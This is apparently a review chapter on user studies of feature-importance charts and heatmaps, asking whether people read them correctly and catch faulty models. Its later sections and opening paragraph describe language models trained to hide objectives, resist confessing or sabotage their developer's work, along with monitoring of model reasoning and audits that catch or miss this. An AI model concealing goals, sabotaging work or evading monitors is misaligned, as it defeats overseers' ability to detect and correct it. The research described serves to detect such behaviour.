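How long monitoring will remain useful is uncertain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns and that Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. They also cite OpenAI's own estimate that its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents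 that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To measure how much the reasoning text helps, Davies and Bearman recommend comparing monitors that read it with monitors that see only the model's actions.

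## How well practitioners read importance scores and plots

Practitioners have to know how to correctly read the scores and plots described so far, and often have to do so in a hurry. Researchers can test how well they do this by planting a fault in a dataset, training a model on it and watching what people conclude from the charts. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can tell a correct reading from one that only sounds plausible.

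### Six problems in an income dataset

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), ran a test of this kind with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task using 1994 US census records, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

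Each participant received a notebook with the data, a trained model and one explanation tool. Six had a generalized additive model (GAM) with its own plots, and five had SHAP charts. Both tools offered a ranking of all the features, a plot for each feature and a breakdown of single predictions, and a printed tutorial explained them. Participants then answered ten questions, six of which touched on the problems:

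| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, allowing for inflation | 10 |
| Too little evidence to debug | Asked how to improve the model, given explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the mean, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 | 4 |
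| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Divided weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Used "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." for the same type of job | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues report that people noticed an average of 2.5 problems each, though the counts in the table give 2.6 (29/11). Most of these were the first two problems, which the questions raised. The other four were visible only in the data and the charts, and the eleven people noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one each. The scoring was also generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as noticing.

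Participants nevertheless felt that they understood the charts, rating their confidence 5.6 out of 7 on average. They rated the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 wrong predictions, where most participants saw that the task was not feasible.

### The spike at age 38

The missing-value problem shows how a fault in the data can distort the plot. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 people in the table are really 38 and that 100 of them (33%) are high earners, making more than $50,000. The researchers then change the recorded age of 250 high earners of other ages to 38. The table now lists 550 people as 38, and 350 of them (64%) are high earners. At 37 and 39 the share is still about a third, so the model's plot for age jumps at 38 and drops back at 39.

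This is leakage, because an age of 38 now partly reveals the label. Held-out records from the same table would contain the same fault, so the model's accuracy on them would not drop. But the model would overestimate the income of new people who really are 38.

Even readers who don't know about the filled-in values have reason to doubt that age 38 has an unusual effect, because little about earning a living changes for a single year of life. One participant noticed that 38 had the highest influence and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average values with a statistical test, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test used the same altered table, so its agreement with SHAP was no evidence that the ages were right.

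Kaur and colleagues call this over-reliance *misuse*, a term from research on automation. They call the opposite, relying on a tool too little, *disuse*, and saw it in two participants. One complained that the GAM software drew pictures without interpreting them. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to double-check every answer, and came to doubt that the tool added much. The second participant also noticed that the axes of different charts had incompatible ranges, which many others missed. Some of what the researchers classed as disuse may therefore have been justified doubt.

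Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, repeated the exercise with ten data scientists at ING Bank. The model predicted whether applicants would repay a credit line secured on their home. Baghele planted the same kind of spike by setting the average age of an applicant's accounts to the mean, 78 months, for 10% of the good borrowers. Nine of the ten noticed it. Participants noticed the less visible faults no more often than before. One noticed the duplicate categories, one the arbitrary categories and two the redundant columns.

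Participants who noticed the spike did not always investigate it. One found it "interesting" and asked why it happened, then rated the explanation 7 out of 7. Baghele classifies this as disuse, because the participant did not use the tool to find out. Kaur and colleagues would probably have called it misuse, so it is hard to compare the two studies on which problem is more common.

The bank's data scientists were also more cautious about the model as a whole, rating its readiness to deploy at 2.85 out of 7. Several wanted to ask business colleagues whether its behaviour made sense. Baghele suspects that familiar features such as age and education would have led to more misuse and disuse, because people have their own ideas about what those features should do. That could explain the difference in who noticed the spike, but the two groups also differed in employer and line of work. Baghele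 analysed all the interviews alone because the data were confidential.

### A survey with scrambled feature names

Kaur and colleagues could not tell from 11 participants whether people were responding to the content of the charts or just to having charts. They therefore surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups saw GAM charts and two saw SHAP charts. In each pair, one group saw the true charts and the other saw charts with the feature names scrambled so that the least important features appeared at the top.

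Scrambling the names lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable. It did not measurably change their confidence that the explanations were reasonable, or their opinion on whether the model was ready to deploy. Only 18% gave a low rating for deployment, 14% were neutral, and about two-thirds were in favour. Few people in any group voiced a specific suspicion. Participants who saw scrambled names correctly sensed a problem, but they doubted the unchanged model more than the false chart.

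Scrambling also had no effect on how accurately people read the charts. They had to answer questions such as which feature was third most important according to the explanation, and a person can answer these correctly even from a false chart.

The GAM groups did better than the SHAP groups. They read the charts more accurately, felt more confident of understanding them, reported less mental effort and, with scrambled names, doubted the model more. However, the two tools explained different models. Computing SHAP values for the GAM was not feasible, so the SHAP charts described LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees. The two models were almost equally accurate (0.907 and 0.904), but LightGBM can learn interactions between features. These interactions spread SHAP's dots for one feature into a cloud, whereas a GAM has a single line. The survey therefore compares two combinations of model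 and display, and can't show whether SHAP charts of the GAM would have been as hard to read.

Kaur and colleagues planned five comparisons for each of eight outcomes and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Even if nothing had any effect, about two of the 40 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The effect of scrambling on confidence in the model was much too strong to be one of these. The lack of an effect on deployment is less certain, because a small difference can go undetected in groups of about 50 and no participant faced the consequences of deploying the model.

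The survey also asked people to describe what the axes meant. Each chart had an axis for the score, and the researchers graded the descriptions of it:

| Description of the score axis | Ranking of all features | Plot of one feature | Single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.9% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 1.9% | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 48.2% | 43.0% | 23.4% |
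| No understanding | 48.0% | 47.6% | 54.6% |

People in the last row often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the true label. Those who only repeated the title may have known more than they wrote, since this was a long online survey with open questions. Even if we count all of them as understanding the score, about half of the participants did not understand it.

### Experience and reading accuracy

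In the survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses, and some of the relations are weak. Experience correlated at −0.17 with confidence in the explanations, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, though they describe the two as strongly related. People's confidence in their own understanding correlated more strongly with their accuracy, at 0.49. That confidence therefore helped somewhat to distinguish better readers from worse ones, even though it was a poor guide to whether a person had noticed a fault.

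*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Kaur co-wrote, found no advantage for experts. In it, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore records of Titanic passengers and answered ten multiple-choice questions. Novices answered 80.9% correctly and experts 74.2%, and average confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups. The 6.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, so it isn't evidence that novices read SHAP output better. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style, saying that novices studied every plot while experts skimmed for what was relevant to their own hypotheses. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so none of the experts had decades of practice.

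Naqvi and colleagues' recruitment also exposed a problem with online studies of practitioners that a survey without interviews would have had difficulty detecting. In a first round, 400 people scored highly on a test of AI knowledge. But when the researchers interviewed participants from that round, most knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the session. The researchers discarded the round and recruited again through trusted networks.

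### When two methods disagree

A feature importance chart is harder to read correctly when another method produces a different-looking chart for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four considered the numbers from different methods not comparable, so they did not mind when the numbers differed. But they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs.

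Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. If A<sub>k</sub> and B<sub>k</sub> are the sets of the k highest-ranked features in two explanations, *feature agreement* is the share they have in common:

|A<sub>k</sub> ∩ B<sub>k</sub>| / k

*Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position, *sign agreement* counts only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* counts only those that match in both position and sign. Two other measures compare the order of any features the user selects.

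A small example shows what the measures capture. Suppose a bank's risk score is 30B − 2Y, where B is 1 for applicants who have been bankrupt and 0 for others, and Y is the number of years in the current job. One applicant in ten has been bankrupt, and the average time in a job is six years. For an applicant who has never been bankrupt and has held her job for ten years, three methods give:

| Method | Bankruptcy | Years in job | Ranked first |
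|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +30 | −2 | Bankruptcy |
| Gradient × input | 0 | −20 | Years in job |
| Shapley value | −3 | −8 | Years in job |

With k = 2, the gradient and the Shapley values have a feature agreement of 1 because both lists contain the same two features. Their rank agreement is 0 because the lists put those features in opposite order, and their sign agreement is 1/2 because the signs match only for years in the job.

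Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to four datasets, six methods and eight models. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. The methods disagreed more on data with more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on simpler logistic regressions.

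Some of the measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. For the defendants, the comparison used the top five of seven features, so any two lists share at least three features, and random lists would have a feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, on average. Rank agreement can understate how similar two lists are. If two lists contain the same features in the same order, except that the last feature in one comes first in the other, every position differs and the score is 0.

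### Different methods, different questions

Both scores in the example are correct. The gradient measures how much the applicant's risk would change per unit change in her record, and a bankruptcy would add 30 points. The Shapley value compares her with the average applicant, and having no bankruptcy puts her 3 points below average. A data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen a bankruptcy feature count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called this "a clear disagreement", but both signs could have been correct.

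Several measured patterns fit this account. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed. In a weighted sum like the bank's, the two methods in each pair give identical answers if integrated gradients uses a zero baseline. On photographs, LIME and SHAP both worked by removing the same image regions, and their feature agreement was 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

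Different definitions of importance may not fully explain why the methods disagree. On news text, SHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were only about 0.2 to 0.4, even though LIME, like SHAP, works by removing words. But a practitioner who uses two methods to check each other first needs to know whether they measure the same thing, which the agreement scores don't show.

In 2022, Dennis Collaris, Hilde Weerts and colleagues studied what data scientists expect importance scores for single predictions to mean. They distinguish gradient methods, which measure the effect of a small change in a feature, from *ablation* methods, which measure what happens when the feature's actual value is removed. Many of the data scientists interviewed had expectations that their technique did not meet, according to *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Eindhoven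 University of Technology's Cursor. Some expected a score to combine both meanings, which in the bank example would require one number to be both +30 and −3.

A newer experiment measured one of these mistakes in people outside the field. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed SHAP charts of predicted house prices to 546 people online. The participants had at least a bachelor's degree but were not recruited as practitioners. When asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased, 91% predicted a rise or a fall, although the scores do not contain that information. Similarly, an applicant's Shapley value of −3 for bankruptcy could lead someone to think that bankruptcy lowers risk, when going bankrupt would add 30 points. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants also relied on common sense about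 houses, so we can't tell from the 91% figure how many misread the scores.

### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to compare pairs of explanations. Each person saw five pairs, and each pair used two methods to explain the same risk prediction for one defendant. Participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. They then chose which to rely on, or answered that it depends. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%.

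A third of participants' reasons for preferring one explanation over another concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when looking for faults. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who preferred the more intuitive explanation might have discarded this one and missed the possible bias.

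The study's introduction and conclusion emphasise that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite or well-documented method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Twelve out of 14 is a worrying share, but the sample is too small to estimate how practitioners in general behave.

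### Why people accept misleading charts

Kaur and colleagues think that many participants fitted a story to whatever the chart showed. One survey participant saw scrambled names and still found that education, marriage and race made "actual sense" of a high predicted income. Consistent with this, scrambling did not lower survey participants' confidence in the explanations. The researchers suggest that charts encourage quick judgements where slow reasoning is needed, but they did not test this by varying how long or how carefully people thought. Okeson and colleagues found that additional rankings made people less sure of their first account, so showing more rankings may be one way to get people to question such a story.

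The evidence that people trust a tool because it is popular is weaker. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another assumed that SHAP's developers had good reasons for showing SHAP values. These remarks come from interviews, and Baghele heard none like them at the bank. Participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues may have preferred SHAP partly because of its reputation, but they also had other reasons. None of the studies tested the idea directly by presenting the same tool as popular to some people and obscure to others.

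Unclear scales are the best-supported source of confusion, because the survey measured how few people could describe the score axis. Some of Baghele's participants also wondered whether scores were normalised, or struggled to read values from an axis marked only −2, 0 and 2. It is less clear whether this confusion causes people to miss faults. Survey participants who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, but they also tended to have more experience.

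Redrawing the charts may not help much. Collaris and colleagues compared bar charts with SHAP's waterfall plots and found no clear difference in understanding. Force plots, which squeeze all the contributions into one horizontal bar, did worse in the first of their two experiments. In the second, the team reversed the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved positive contributions in the force plot to the right, where people expect them. Neither change produced a notable improvement. Explaining the score better might help more, though participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey already had a tutorial that explained it.

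## Whether explanations help people find a faulty model

In a well-known small experiment with photographs of huskies and wolves, explanations exposed a faulty model. Later experiments tested whether people can use explanations to find faulty models when nobody has chosen the examples for them or told them what to look for.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

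They then showed ten photographs and the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabelled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They answered the same questions again after seeing the photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had contributed to the prediction.

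After the 27 students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But 17 had distrusted the classifier from the start, and nearly half had already thought of snow, perhaps because both of its mistakes suggested that cue. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the 13 additional students might have thought of snow on a second look. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can confirm a cue that the examples already reveal.

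Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people without machine-learning expertise to choose between their classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity and a second version, trained without many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone relying on held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one. Participants who saw explanations of a few posts from both classifiers were good at picking the better one. Their task was easier than that of most practitioners because they had a sounder model to compare against.

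### Dogs on planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked separately whether a heatmap shows a fault and whether people act on it. To answer the first question, they trained a network on images of birds against sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The network labelled 97% of empty skies and forests as the animal it had seen there in training, so it had learned to rely on the backgrounds. They then compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, so most of the heatmaps did show the fault. The other two methods scored below 0.1.

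For the second question, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The models they judged identified ten breeds of dog. In one faulty model's training data, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. Another faulty model had learned from random labels. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether each model was ready for sale. The median ratings were:

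| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last two figures in the bottom row may be swapped. The appendix gives a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad and 1.94 for integrated gradients, but SmoothGrad's mean can't be 1.31 if half of its ratings were 2 or higher.

Participants rejected the model with planted backgrounds less firmly than the other faulty models, and some recommended selling it. According to the paper's abstract, participants failed to identify defective models using heatmaps. That seems too strong. With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, the median rating for this model was two points lower than for the normal model, and most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected. With integrated gradients, participants rated the two models alike.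 Everyone saw heatmaps, so it is unclear how much of the doubt came from the maps and how much came from seeing that every beagle was pictured in a canyon.

Wrong predictions were the main reason participants rejected the model with random labels, a network whose last layer the researchers had reset, and a network applied to breeds it had never learned. An accuracy score would have exposed all three faults. Subtler labelling errors might escape both accuracy scores and heatmaps. When Adebayo and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels in the birds-and-dogs data, the heatmap for a mislabelled photograph looked much like the one from a network that had learned the correct label, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99. They acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in an unfamiliar task. Few people could spot a wrong label on an X-ray, for example.

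### Known and unknown signals

In these experiments, the researchers knew what the fault was and chose pictures that contained it. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for reading knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

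To build such models, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to the linked class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They then made three comparisons between heatmaps:

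- For a *known signal*, they compared the faulty model's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that colours only the signal. A high similarity means that the heatmap shows the fault.
- For an *unknown signal*, they compared the heatmaps of the faulty and normal models on an image without the signal. A high similarity means that the engineer would see nothing unusual.
- For *false alarms*, they compared the two models' heatmaps on an image with the signal. A high similarity means that the normal model also appears to rely on it.

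For the X-rays of hands, the scores were as follows. The gradient-based column covers the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Comparison | Tag, gradient-based | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient-based | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

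The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but hardly showed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model with the tag added or removed, but does not prove that the model depends on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown signal. The Guided Backpropagation results support this directly, because the faulty and normal models' maps were highly similar. For the other methods, the similarity was weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and the maps of two normal models trained from different random starts might differ as much. Comparing the maps of two normal models would have shown how much of the difference came from the fault.

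### Concept scores and influential training images

A *concept activation* method tests whether a network responds to an idea that the practitioner chooses. The method in this study is called TCAV, and it works in four steps:

1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that do not.
2. Record the network's activations for all of them at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights give a direction v that stands for the concept.
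3. For each image of the class in question, calculate the gradient g of the class score with respect to the activations, and multiply it by the direction: g · v.
4. Count the share of images for which the result is positive. This share is the concept's score.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the tag's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one X-ray is (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so moving the activations slightly towards "tag" would raise the class score. If the dot product is positive for 90 of 100 X-rays, the concept scores 0.9. Because a direction can arise by chance, Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times and tested whether the results were statistically significant.

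The scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but were poor at revealing reliance on blur even when blur was tested. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty model's scores from the normal model's, so an engineer who never thought to test the tag would see only an ordinary list of bones and joints.

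Another method ranks training images by *influence*, an estimate of how much the model's error on a given test image would change if a training image were missing. If the test image has a tag and the most influential training images all have one too, the model may rely on it. In a small 2020 trial by Adebayo and colleagues with 50 images on planted backgrounds, an average of 91% of the top-ranked 1% of training images had the planted background. This check also requires a test image with the signal. A common quality measure for such rankings, the number of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, can be misleading. It can rise when a model relies on a tag, because the tagged images all belong to one class.

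### What warned and unwarned people decided

To find out how people use these displays, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

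| Display | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating below the neutral 3. The researchers therefore conclude that concept scores were the only effective method, and that they worked only for a visible signal people knew about in advance.

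The table also supports a less pessimistic view of heatmaps. Without a warning, people rated the faulty model 3 if they saw any explanation and 4 if they saw none, a statistically significant difference. Influential images did not help people tell the models apart, because they lowered the normal model's rating as well. But heatmaps and concept scores each produced a one-point gap between the normal and faulty models, with or without a warning. Among people who saw concept scores, the warning lowered the ratings of both models, so it seems to have made them more suspicious in general rather than more discerning. That suspicion could prevent the release of a faulty model, but it could also delay the release of a sound one.

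Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The study therefore supports an exact ranking of the methods less well than it supports the finding that these displays don't lead most people to reject a faulty model.

### Finding the input that reveals the fault

If a hand X-ray has no tag, the model has to use something else, and a faithful heatmap will show that. The heatmap may look reasonable, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the tag were there. To see the fault, the engineer needs an image with the tag and an explanation for the class linked to it. She is unlikely to look for such an image unless she already suspects the tag.

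The engineer might still come across a tagged image by chance. If 5% of her images carry the tag and she inspects 20 at random, the chance that she sees none is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. If 1% carry it, the chance is 82%. Her odds therefore depend on where the images come from. The unknown-signal comparison assumes that she has only images without the signal, but held-out images from the same source as the training data would include tagged ones. A drop in accuracy appears mainly on images without the tag, so an engineer who inspects only data from a new hospital may see that accuracy has fallen but find nothing in the heatmaps to explain it.

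Ribeiro and colleagues built a method for choosing which examples to show people. It gives each word an importance based on its weights in the explanations of all the posts, then picks posts to make the total importance of the words in their explanations as high as possible, counting each word once. If it has already picked a post whose explanation contains words with importances of 3 and 2, a second post with the same two words adds nothing, so it picks a third with a new word of importance 1.5. In the comparison of the two text classifiers, people did better with posts chosen this way than with random ones.

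This reduces the need to suspect a particular word in advance, but the word must still occur in the data, and the viewer must recognise it as irrelevant. Images are harder because the same cue can look different in each one. Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection of images to future work. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

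### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

People can also search for an unknown fault by choosing their own inputs and following up on what they find. An *auditing game* tests how well this works. One team trains a model with a known fault, and auditors who have not been told what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a language model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Human research teams investigated the model, and internal features from sparse autoencoders helped them uncover the goal.

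The auditors' success is stronger than that in the husky experiment, because they had to find the revealing inputs themselves. But it can't provide a reliable success rate. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Auditors in a game also know there is something to find, while an engineer checking an ordinary model doesn't.

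Anthropic gave the same game to automated agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features. In one published example, the agent suspected from the internal features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent won the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, much as Kaur and colleagues' participants settled on an explanation that fitted the chart. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

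Anthropic found that examining internal features and searching the training data were key to winning the auditing game. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on other models. The agents also had trouble keeping track of long investigations in ways that people would not, which makes them imperfect substitutes for human auditors in testing which tools would help people.

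### A benchmark with 56 faulty models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested agents on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, then trained them not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

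With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Some behaviours, including flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, so the agent could find them without the model admitting to them. The most useful tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and an attempt to steer the models towards honesty reduced the rate to 22.3%.

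A difference in tools may explain why autoencoders did poorly in AuditBench but not in Anthropic's study. The AuditBench agent saw internal features from only 50 general prompts. A feature linked to a behaviour that appears in a few political conversations might not be active on any of those prompts, just as a heatmap of an untagged X-ray can't show the tag. The most successful tools produced many different inputs, which gave the hidden behaviour more chances to appear.

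A tool could also produce the right evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate relevant results from noise, or did not turn evidence into a hypothesis. Some participants had similar difficulty with the dog classifiers and recommended the model even though the heatmaps highlighted the backgrounds.

The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The best tools lost most of their advantage when the model had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. AuditBench included no human auditors, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

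### People and agents on the same models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five models at Anthropic, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations and wrote reports. A researcher who helps audit Anthropic's models before release then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

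The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three sabotaging models a probability of sabotage above 97% and each of the others less than 50%. The agent's reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of notes, because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. One score measured how bizarre a model's behaviour was, which helped him find suspicious conversations without knowing what form the sabotage took.

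Similarly, a global SHAP ranking can hide a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people. In this test, the local evidence was available and someone had time to read it. But the test involved one experienced auditor and five models, and random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Treutlein and colleagues also say that the saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, and that the agent would have caught all three by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

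## Whether explanations help people predict a model and trust it rightly

An engineer who has checked a model and found no faults still needs to know how it will behave on new inputs and when to accept its answers. Researchers use *forward simulation* to test whether people can predict a model's behaviour. Participants study examples of that behaviour, often with explanations, and then predict the model's output for new inputs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

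The test can expose gaps in understanding that people haven't noticed. For example, someone who treats the employed homeowner's attributions of 12 and 8 as fixed weights will predict the wrong bank score for an applicant who has a job but doesn't own a home.

Forward simulation can also overstate how well people understand a model. If a model labels 95% of animal photographs correctly, a person who names every animal correctly will match it 95% of the time without knowing anything about the model. If people can still see explanations during the test, an explanation may reveal the model's answer. Someone who predicts a model well may also be unable to say what it relies on or notice when it is wrong.

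### Heatmaps of huskies, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six heatmap methods on three image tasks. One model separated huskies from wolves by the background, like the classifier in the LIME experiment. Another separated leaves of two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third was a standard image network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, each model was wrong on half of the images, so a person who named the animal correctly would match the model's answer only half of the time.

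Participants saw 15 training images in three batches, each image with the model's prediction. After each batch they predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. One group never saw heatmaps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model. The results cover 723 of the 1,150 people recruited, about 30 in each group. Averaged over the three tests, the percentages of correct predictions were:

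| Display during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

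Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and none of the methods helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM's blurry maps may have worked well on the huskies because a blurry patch is enough to show that a model uses the background.

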